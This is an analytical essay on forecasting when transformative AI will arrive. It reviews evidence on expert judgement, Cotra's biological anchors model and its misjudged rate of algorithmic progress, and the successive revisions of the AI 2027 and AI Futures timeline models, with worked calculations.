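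The elaborate models had long records of quantities such as economic growth. Records of AI ability are much shorter, but they are long enough for the simple rule of continuing the trend in a straight line. Anyone who claims insight into what AI will do next year should therefore have to beat that rule, since a coin flip is too easy to beat.

Most of Tetlock's questions looked no more than five years ahead, but a few looked much further. From 2022, researchers could score forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons, and forecasts from 1997 about whose borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did so in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), averaging the results over 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than other forecasters, with a Brier score of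 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

So expert judgement can retain some value for 25 years, but the evidence is thin. It comes from four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only three countries declared nuclear weapons. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and progress in AI has not been slow.

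### The Good Judgment Project

Judgement did better when researchers looked for people who were good at it. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It trained volunteers in probability, picked out the most accurate as superforecasters and combined many people's answers by formula. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead.

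One popular claim about the project is that its best amateurs, the superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the US think tank IFP, traced this claim to an unpublished study that found a gap of 35%. The study used a better method to combine the superforecasters' answers than to combine the analysts', so an unknown part of the gap came from the difference in method.

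One such method makes the combined forecast more extreme than the average. Suppose a question starts at even odds and two people, each with separate evidence, both arrive at 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Tetlock explains in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* that the adjustment should be larger when the forecasters' viewpoints are more diverse. Many AI forecasters look at the same charts and talk to one another, so the adjustment should be small for them.

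The tournament is good evidence that selected people can forecast events a few months away. But its questions were about politics, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most of them closed within a year. Tetlock also said in the Edge class that hardly anyone clearly beats chance on five-year questions, and that those who do are no better than simple extrapolation.

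### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Some intuition is very good. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, without at first being able to explain how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied successes like this one, agree on when to trust it. The environment must have stable regularities, so that the signs a person notices are connected with what happens next. The person must also have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not reliable evidence that either condition is met.

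AI forecasting meets these conditions to very different degrees at one year and at ten.

| Condition | One year out | Ten years out |
|---|---|---|
| Stable regularities | Partly. Trends such as time horizons have lasted for years, although their pace has changed | Doubtful. Nobody has seen which signs come ten years before AGI |
| Practice with prompt feedback | Some. Results arrive every year, but many questions succeed or fail together | Almost none. A ten-year forecast from December 2016 comes due only now |

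Someone who has made yearly AI forecasts since 2020 has had about six rounds of feedback, whereas chess masters need something like 10,000 hours of play to develop their skill. People who work with AI systems all day get quick feedback, but it mostly teaches them what present systems can do. Kahneman and Klein warn that skill at one task often doesn't carry over to related tasks. Financial analysts, for example, may be good at judging a company's prospects but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, a researcher may be excellent at judging whether a new model is impressive but unable to predict much about when AGI will arrive. This weakens any comparison between the researcher's judgement and a mechanic's ability to diagnose an engine by ear.

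Kahneman and Klein go further and call long-term political forecasting impossible, citing Tetlock's study of experts. The nuclear forecasts suggest that claim is too strong, though the specialists who made them could study decades of weapons programmes, some successful and some abandoned.

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for using a statistical formula: a trustworthy set of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. A one-year forecast of a benchmark score can meet most of these conditions, but a forecast of AGI in ten years lacks at least the body of similar cases. The failure of intuition at that range is therefore not a reason to trust a formula instead.

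### Breaking questions up and adjusting the answer

Forecasters often mix the two methods by splitting a hard question into easier ones. This worked for the Hodgkin's biopsies, where doctors judged each feature and a formula combined their judgements. But the researchers had the patients' survival times, which they could use to work out how to combine those judgements.

Splitting a question into scenarios made some forecasts worse in an exercise that Tetlock gave some of his experts. They first gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, which correctly added to 100%. They then gave probabilities for a longer list of scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Collins reports that these added to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. Each scenario apparently seemed plausible on its own. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to add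 to 100%, their forecasts were less accurate than before, and no better than the hedgehogs'.

A chain of necessary steps has the opposite danger. If AGI required five developments and a forecaster gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. Few people could defend choosing 80% over 90%, or the reverse, but using 90% nearly doubles the answer.

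Splitting a forecast by year can at least expose contradictions. For a constant yearly chance *f*, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>, so 3% a year comes to 26% over ten years. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up. Few AI forecasters believe in a constant yearly chance, but anyone who says 3% a year and 10% for the decade needs to explain why the yearly chance will fall.

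The other mixed practice is to calculate first and then adjust the result by judgement. Meehl's best-known example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A formula that doesn't account for broken legs still gives 90%, and anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it. The risk is that people make such exceptions too often. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied companies whose staff adjusted the sales forecasts of a statistical program. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because staff made them when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion. Small adjustments often improved accuracy little or reduced it, and upward adjustments were less reliable than downward ones.

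Company staff make thousands of adjustments and learn within weeks whether each one helped. An all-things-considered AI forecast also adjusts a model's result, but forecasters have far less opportunity to learn from it. Lifland could point to something specific that his model left out, the automation of chip research. A general feeling that a model's date is too early would be much harder to check. Meehl proposed recording how often a person's exceptions turn out to be right. AI forecasters can start such a record by publishing the model's date beside their own, with the reason for the difference.

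## The biological anchors model and what its errors showed

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Her draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, became the best-known explicit model of AI timelines. Six years later, readers can compare several of its inputs with what happened.

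Cotra chose computation partly because it is easy to measure. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A lack of computation also seemed to be what held AI back. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), a summary of the report, notes that many successful methods had existed for decades before researchers had computers fast enough to make them competitive. The model therefore estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could pay for it.

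### How much computation training would take

The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it as a guide. For most of her estimates, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

*training FLOP = F × H × KP*<sup>*α*</sup>

*F* is the computation the AI performs while taking in as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that the AI would need ten times that, because she thought 2020 designs were somewhat cruder than the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, which she estimated at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The last term, *KP*<sup>*α*</sup>, is the number of training examples. With *α* at about 0.8, a network twice as large needs 1.7 times as many examples.

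*H* is the effective horizon, roughly how long the AI must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It might be seconds or minutes for answering customers' phone calls and months for learning a difficult new skill. Cotra found horizons from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A horizon of about eight hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds) and 10¹⁴ examples, for instance, give 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

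Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other comparisons with biology, making six "anchors" in all. The table combines her weights with the typical values in Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
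| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | Training takes more than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

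Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She doubted the lifetime anchor because machines need many more examples than people do, and because it gave too much probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She gave an 80% chance that the amount of computation estimated by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and wrote that she could see how someone else might say a third.

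Adding the weights from the top of the table gives a running total of 35% before the medium-horizon anchor and 65% with it included. The amount of compute with a 50% chance of being enough is therefore close to the middle of that anchor, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra then projected how much computation the largest training run could use in each year from 2025 to 2100:

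*effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms*

She started with a run costing $1 billion in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending would double about every two years at first, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a share she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

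Here is a simplified calculation for 2045, with a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms.

- Eight halvings of the price since 2025 give 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2⁸, or about 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar.
- Spending has reached its ceiling. If US GDP grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it is about $440 billion.
- That money buys about 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP.
- Ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency since 2020 multiply this by 1,024, for an effective total of 4.6 × 10³⁴.

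This is slightly above 3 × 10³⁴, so the shortcut gives even odds by about 2044. The full model has a later median, 2052, partly because Cotra also limited the total gain from algorithms and let spending growth slow before it reached its ceiling. The model gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Few of the inputs were direct measurements.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
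| Parameters in the network | Ratio measured in existing networks, extrapolated |
| Growth of training data with network size | Experiments and theory |
| The brain's computation | Judgement informed by neuroscience |
| Horizon lengths and anchor weights | Judgement |
| Price of computation | Measured trend, adjusted by judgement |
| Spending | Judgement from company budgets and past megaprojects |
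| Algorithmic efficiency | Measured for image recognition, then slowed by judgement |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) kept Cotra's computation requirements but took the prices, spending and algorithmic progress from superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. This moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest reason was spending, which the superforecasters expected to double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure that developers had already passed when Hadshar wrote in July 2023. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question was only about image recognition.

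### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method was a mistake. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with forecasters who had tried something similar. The first is Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the computation a mind needs depends on how it is built, and that evolution and engineers work so differently that the figure for one is almost no guide to the figure for the other. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought AGI would come well before 2050 but gave few numbers. In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), an account of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander mentions his half-serious offer of even odds on 2030.

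Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. He developed the point in a Cold Takes post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous network with known methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI. If that route becomes affordable by some date, a more efficient one could still get there sooner, so the calculation gives a rough latest date.

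Yudkowsky had already answered this in his essay. If Cotra knew her estimate was probably too late, she should have moved it earlier until she no longer expected to be wrong in a particular direction. This seems right for the median, though not for every part of the forecast. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high in the near term, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low in the long term, because researchers would find other routes.

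The objection to the anchors themselves is strongest when progress is slow. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 powers of ten. Cotra's growth rates after 2025 combine to about 2.5-fold a year, and covering that gap at this pace takes 33 years, so the choice of anchor could move the forecast date by decades. At tenfold a year, the same gap takes 13 years.

AI methods have so far not changed as drastically as Yudkowsky expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, concludes that developers improved AI mostly by adding computation and using it more efficiently, as Cotra had assumed. Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with correctly judging that a forecast in the 2050s was too late, although the reason was rapid progress with the existing method rather than a new one.

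### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

Cotra explained in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her personal median was now 2040, mainly because she had changed her mind about what transformative AI had to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself. If AI made that field ten times faster, ten years of work towards an automated scientist would take one. Coding systems also looked easier to train with quick feedback, which favoured the shorter horizons.

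She also made some changes that pushed her forecast later, because language models had found fewer commercial uses than she had expected. Overall, though, the period in which her probability rose from 10% to 60% moved from about 2032–2064 to about 2026–2050.

Faster algorithmic progress was not one of Cotra's main reasons for the earlier date. A reader asked her about it, having heard that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year rather than every two and a half years. Her revision moved the date in the right direction but did not correct the input that proved to be the worst.

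In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had earlier built an outside-view model, published a model based on Cotra's that added the effect of AI on AI research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks needed to improve chips and algorithms. Those improvements raise effective compute further, and promising results attract more investment. According to Astral Codex Ten, this addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

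The extra speed comes mostly at the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. This feedback had hardly begun by 2025, so it can't explain why AI was ahead of Cotra's schedule by then.

### Crox's report card on Davidson's model

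By 2025 Epoch AI had measured how fast the inputs were growing. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put these measurements into the interactive version of Davidson's model, whose original forecast for AI able to automate the whole economy was 2040. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the model.

Crox also changed a second input, the computation needed for full automation. Davidson had assumed that AI needs a million times more effective compute to do all tasks than to do 1% of them. Crox judged that the systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Extrapolating from that point lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

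| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Epoch AI's measurements alone moved the date in Davidson's model by about six years, to late 2034, so Alexander's review overstates their effect when it says the model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Crox's headline date of 2030 also depends on the 2.5% figure, which he admits is the more debatable change and hard to ground in data. He thought 1% and 10% were plausible too. His scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035. The fastest had full automation by the end of this year, and no company has announced anything like that.

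### Which of Cotra's inputs was wrong

Alexander applied the same measurements to Cotra's report. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, which means efficiency tripled every year. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by 59,000.

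Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten also puts the forecast growth at 3.6-fold, but Cotra's settings for the years after 2025 give only 2.5-fold, the same as Crox's figure for Davidson.

The shortcut from the 2045 example shows roughly how much each correction matters. All of these dates use Cotra's starting point in 2025, her 1% ceiling on spending and the requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

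| Yearly growth | Even odds by about |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2044 |
| Physical computation 3.6-fold, algorithms unchanged | 2044 |
| Algorithms 1.7-fold, physical computation unchanged | 2039 |
| Algorithms threefold, physical computation unchanged | 2032 |
| Physical computation 3.6-fold and algorithms threefold | 2030 |

Faster growth in physical computation does not change the date by itself. Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2031 instead of 2042, but it is at the ceiling by 2044 either way. Algorithmic progress alone moves the date by 12 years, which supports Alexander's view that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations. The shortcut already gave a date eight years earlier than Cotra's full model, so the differences between rows are more informative than the dates themselves. The corrected rows also leave out her limits on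 the total gain from algorithms. At threefold a year, gains would reach a 1,000-fold limit in only about six years.

The 1.7-fold row shows the rate Cotra would have used if she had followed her main source without adjustment. That source, a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, measured how much computation it took to match the image recognition of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. In the shortcut, her adjustment accounts for about five of the 12 years, and the study's own rate accounts for the other seven.

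Her reasoning was sensible, but later research suggested the opposite. Researchers have already found most of the efficiency improvements for easy tasks, such as matching a 2012 result in 2019, so efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where many improvements remain.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date, and that if one input had produced a date that seemed too early, Cotra might have adjusted another without intending to deceive. Alexander replied that hers was the only study of its kind available, which left little room to choose. The commenter pointed out that Cotra had found several other ways to get an earlier date in her 2022 update. Nobody can settle this from the published model, since it records the inputs she used but not any she tried and rejected.

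### An error that people could find

Cotra's report explained how she reached 2052, so critics could trace the mistake to a particular study of image recognition. If she had given only the date, they could have called it too late but could not have found the source of the error. She even indicated where to look, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components.

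Some readers noticed weaknesses in the model early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that, despite its complexity, it depended on one or two inputs. He thought the important one was the continued fall in the price of computation, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also found a flaw in how she had handled uncertainty, because the model used a wide range for the computation required but fixed values for how quickly prices would fall and algorithms would improve.

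That flaw caused much of the error. Cotra stated her doubts about algorithmic progress in the text but did not widen the forecast to reflect them, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. A forecast based on judgement could have been just as wrong, but readers would probably have trusted it less than one backed by 200 pages of careful work, even though that work did not prevent one bad growth rate from skewing the date.

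The corrected date of 2030 is still only a forecast. Alexander notes that it fits the current mood, but agreement with other forecasters does not show that the date is right. The corrected growth rates come from measurements, but nobody has measured how much computation transformative AI requires.

The next few years will test that part of the model. Crox's figure of 10²⁷ effective FLOP for late 2024 is relative to 2022 algorithms. Converting it to 2020 algorithms, assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year, and adding two years of growth at 10.7-fold a year gives about 10³⁰ effective FLOP today. That is well past the lifetime anchor, and transformative AI has not arrived, although Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. At the same pace, the largest training runs would reach the middle of the short-horizon anchor in about 2028 and that of the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031.

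## The AI 2027 timelines model and its revisions

Cotra's model forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating the computation it would need. *AI 2027* started instead from the tasks that AI systems could already do, and estimated when they would be able to do work as long and difficult as a programmer's job. This model appeared in April 2025. A new model replaced it that December and has gone through three revisions in 2026. The latest revision followed an estimate of Anthropic's research pace that was very unlikely under the model.

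*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback among the scenario's sources, and the timelines model is one of five research supplements published with it. Much of the model relies on measurements that came out only when the scenario was nearly finished, so the scenario was not derived from the curves described below.

### How METR measures a time horizon

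METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. Speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, for example, takes a specialist about eight hours. METR then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

*odds of success = (h ÷ task length)*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI is as likely to succeed as to fail, and *β* measures how quickly its performance falls off as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a human would need, and the AI might finish a one-hour task in five minutes. Suppose *h* is one hour and *β* is 1. The odds of success are then 2 to 1 on a half-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

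From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's later data, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. Anthropic's models have followed a similar path. The company's *When AI builds itself* gives the horizon of its best model as four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The last increase is equivalent to one doubling every four months.

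The measure has known weaknesses. The people METR timed were not top experts and had not seen the tasks before, so horizons would be shorter if measured against specialists working on their own projects. The recent trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, most estimates for individual models stayed within their old margins of error, but the trend became steeper. The set is also running out of tasks long enough to measure new models. Its longest task takes 30 hours, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from another index that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

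### Two curves from the same starting point

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic aimed the April 2025 model at a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can do an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extended METR's trend:

- It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months.
- Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic a month and a half.
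- About 40% of the probability went to a curve on which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
- The model added a few months for the coder to become cheap enough, and then shortened the whole wait to allow for AI's growing help with research.

The forecasters preferred the other method, which estimated when AI would reach the top score on a research engineering benchmark and then added the time needed to close the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

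The choice of curve has a large effect. Take a required horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one working year. Going there from 15 minutes is an 8,000-fold increase, which takes 13 doublings. On the exponential curve, at 4.5 months each, that is 58 months. On the accelerating curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the wait for *n* doublings is

*months = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9*<sup>*n*</sup>*)*

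The accelerating curve takes 34 months to complete 13 doublings. Starting from April 2025, it reaches that point in early 2028, and the exponential curve reaches it in early 2030.

As *n* grows, 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> shrinks towards zero, so the wait approaches 45 months. On the accelerating curve, the time horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in less than four years and becomes infinite in about January 2029.

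| Required horizon | Exponential curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half (250 working hours) | 45 months | 29 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 58 months | 34 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's required time horizon for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference shifts the forecast by more than two years on the exponential curve and by eight months on the accelerating curve. The forecast therefore depends much less on the required horizon if the curve is accelerating.

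Early data cannot show which curve is right, because after 12 months the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours and the accelerating curve gives 1.9 hours, a gap well within METR's margin of error. Both curves may have been too slow, since Todd put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about six hours, though this was a projection from the other index, not a METR measurement.

### titotal's critique and the replies

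In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique. The physicist, who had no expertise in AI and did not claim any, argued that the mathematics looked rigorous but had little to support it. Most of the examples concerned the accelerating curve.

One problem was that the accelerating curve barely responds to present data. A Reddit user reran the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026. Under the model's formula, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings, which add only 11 months on the accelerating curve but more than 13 years on the exponential one. The exponential half of the model therefore did respond, which moved the median to 2035. The accelerating curve gives nearly the same date for a useless AI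 as for a fairly good one, so that date comes from the curve's assumed shape.

The model also treated the 10% figure as exact, although nobody had measured it. The 34 months would become 44 if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and 26 if each took 15% less. Lifland had given this input a range in an update on 8 June, before titotal published the critique. titotal also objected that the 15-minute starting horizon had no range, even though METR's chart showed error bars.

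titotal then examined the reasons for expecting acceleration at all. The forecasters had argued that developers were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this made acceleration more likely. titotal showed that it implies the opposite. Suppose a company releases one model seven months after finishing it and the next model only one month after finishing it. If the releases are 12 months apart, the company finished the models 18 months apart, so the real pace was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

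The forecasters' better argument was that a person may need fewer new skills to go from one-month projects to two-month projects than to go from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because the internet has many tutorials for short jobs but few worked examples of year-long ones. Neither side had data. There is also a logical argument that progress must accelerate at some point, because an AI able to beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. But that argument gives no reason to think that the acceleration had begun in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

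titotal's other main complaint was that nobody had fitted the curves to the past. Running them backwards is a simple check. At METR's long-run rate, the six years before 2025 contained about ten doublings. The exponential curve, with its 4.5-month doublings, implies 16. The accelerating curve implies nine. So the stranger-looking curve fits the long record better than the plain one, at least before the model's allowance for AI's help with research. That allowance makes past progress slower relative to the present, which brings the exponential curve closer to the record and takes the accelerating curve further away.

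The forecasters replied that they had never meant to continue METR's long-run trend. They thought the pace had already changed in 2024, to a doubling about every four months, and their write-up explained why they expected it to change again. Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections but disagreed about method. In titotal's view, a June revision fixed some of the problems but left most of them in place.

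The exchange improved the model's write-up, and later data support the forecasters' guess about the recent pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. Epoch AI attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports a change of pace, but a speed-up from one new technique differs from doublings that keep getting shorter.

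### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the whole model. The new AI Futures Model simulates an AI company's research, and works in a loop:

- The company's effective compute grows as it buys more computation and finds better algorithms.
- As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the company's coding. The share follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then faster.
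- AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results.
- More coding and better taste produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute again. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and experiments need computation of their own.

The modellers still used METR's trend to work out how much effective compute would be needed to reach the time horizon they chose for an Automated Coder.

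The new model gave later dates. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, while the two versions of the old model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a similar milestone. The biggest reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. For example, a wait of 58 months would shrink to 39 if AI made research 1.5 times as fast on average, but only to 53 if AI made it 10% faster.

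The first revision came in April 2026 and reversed part of this delay. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues had added METR's revised measurements and three new models, and had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than their earlier estimate of every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

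The faster doubling probably shortened Kokotajlo's timeline more than the lower required horizon, which he had adopted after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from a horizon of, say, one hour to one working year takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. The faster rate therefore saves 16 months, while the lower requirement saves about six. The larger part of the revision was also better supported, because the doubling time came mostly from data.

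Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also continued to predict automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions only slight weight because many other researchers expect it later.

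### From time horizons to coding uplift

By August the group no longer thought time horizons were the best basis for the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons, both similar to titotal's objections. The first was that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The second was that people who disagree about how much the trend will accelerate get very different dates from the same data.

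They preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks how far uplift exceeds 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at a steady pace:

*months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))*

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one of the three inputs.

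| Input changed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 32x uplift required | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the figure in the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months, so the choice of threshold matters little. The uplift method's weak point is its starting value, because people disagree about the present uplift.

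The figures of 1.04x and 1.2x come from a METR study. METR thought the study was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose opinion the group respects, put the uplift for AI research as a whole at 1.7x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement somewhere between these figures.

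The doubling time also depends on the staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model in the period, Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. They defend the surveys by arguing that the doubling time is still correct if employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor. This is true, but enthusiasm for a tool often grows as it spreads through a company, so the exaggeration may grow too.

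In May METR (2026) had given little weight to a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cited its earlier findings that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the fact that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he found that every standard economic model he tried implied that researchers' output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

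The August version also included a method based on revenue. AI companies' revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The group extended that trend to the revenue they expected a company with an Automated Coder to have. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and Kokotajlo became a little more confident because all three gave him nearly the same date.

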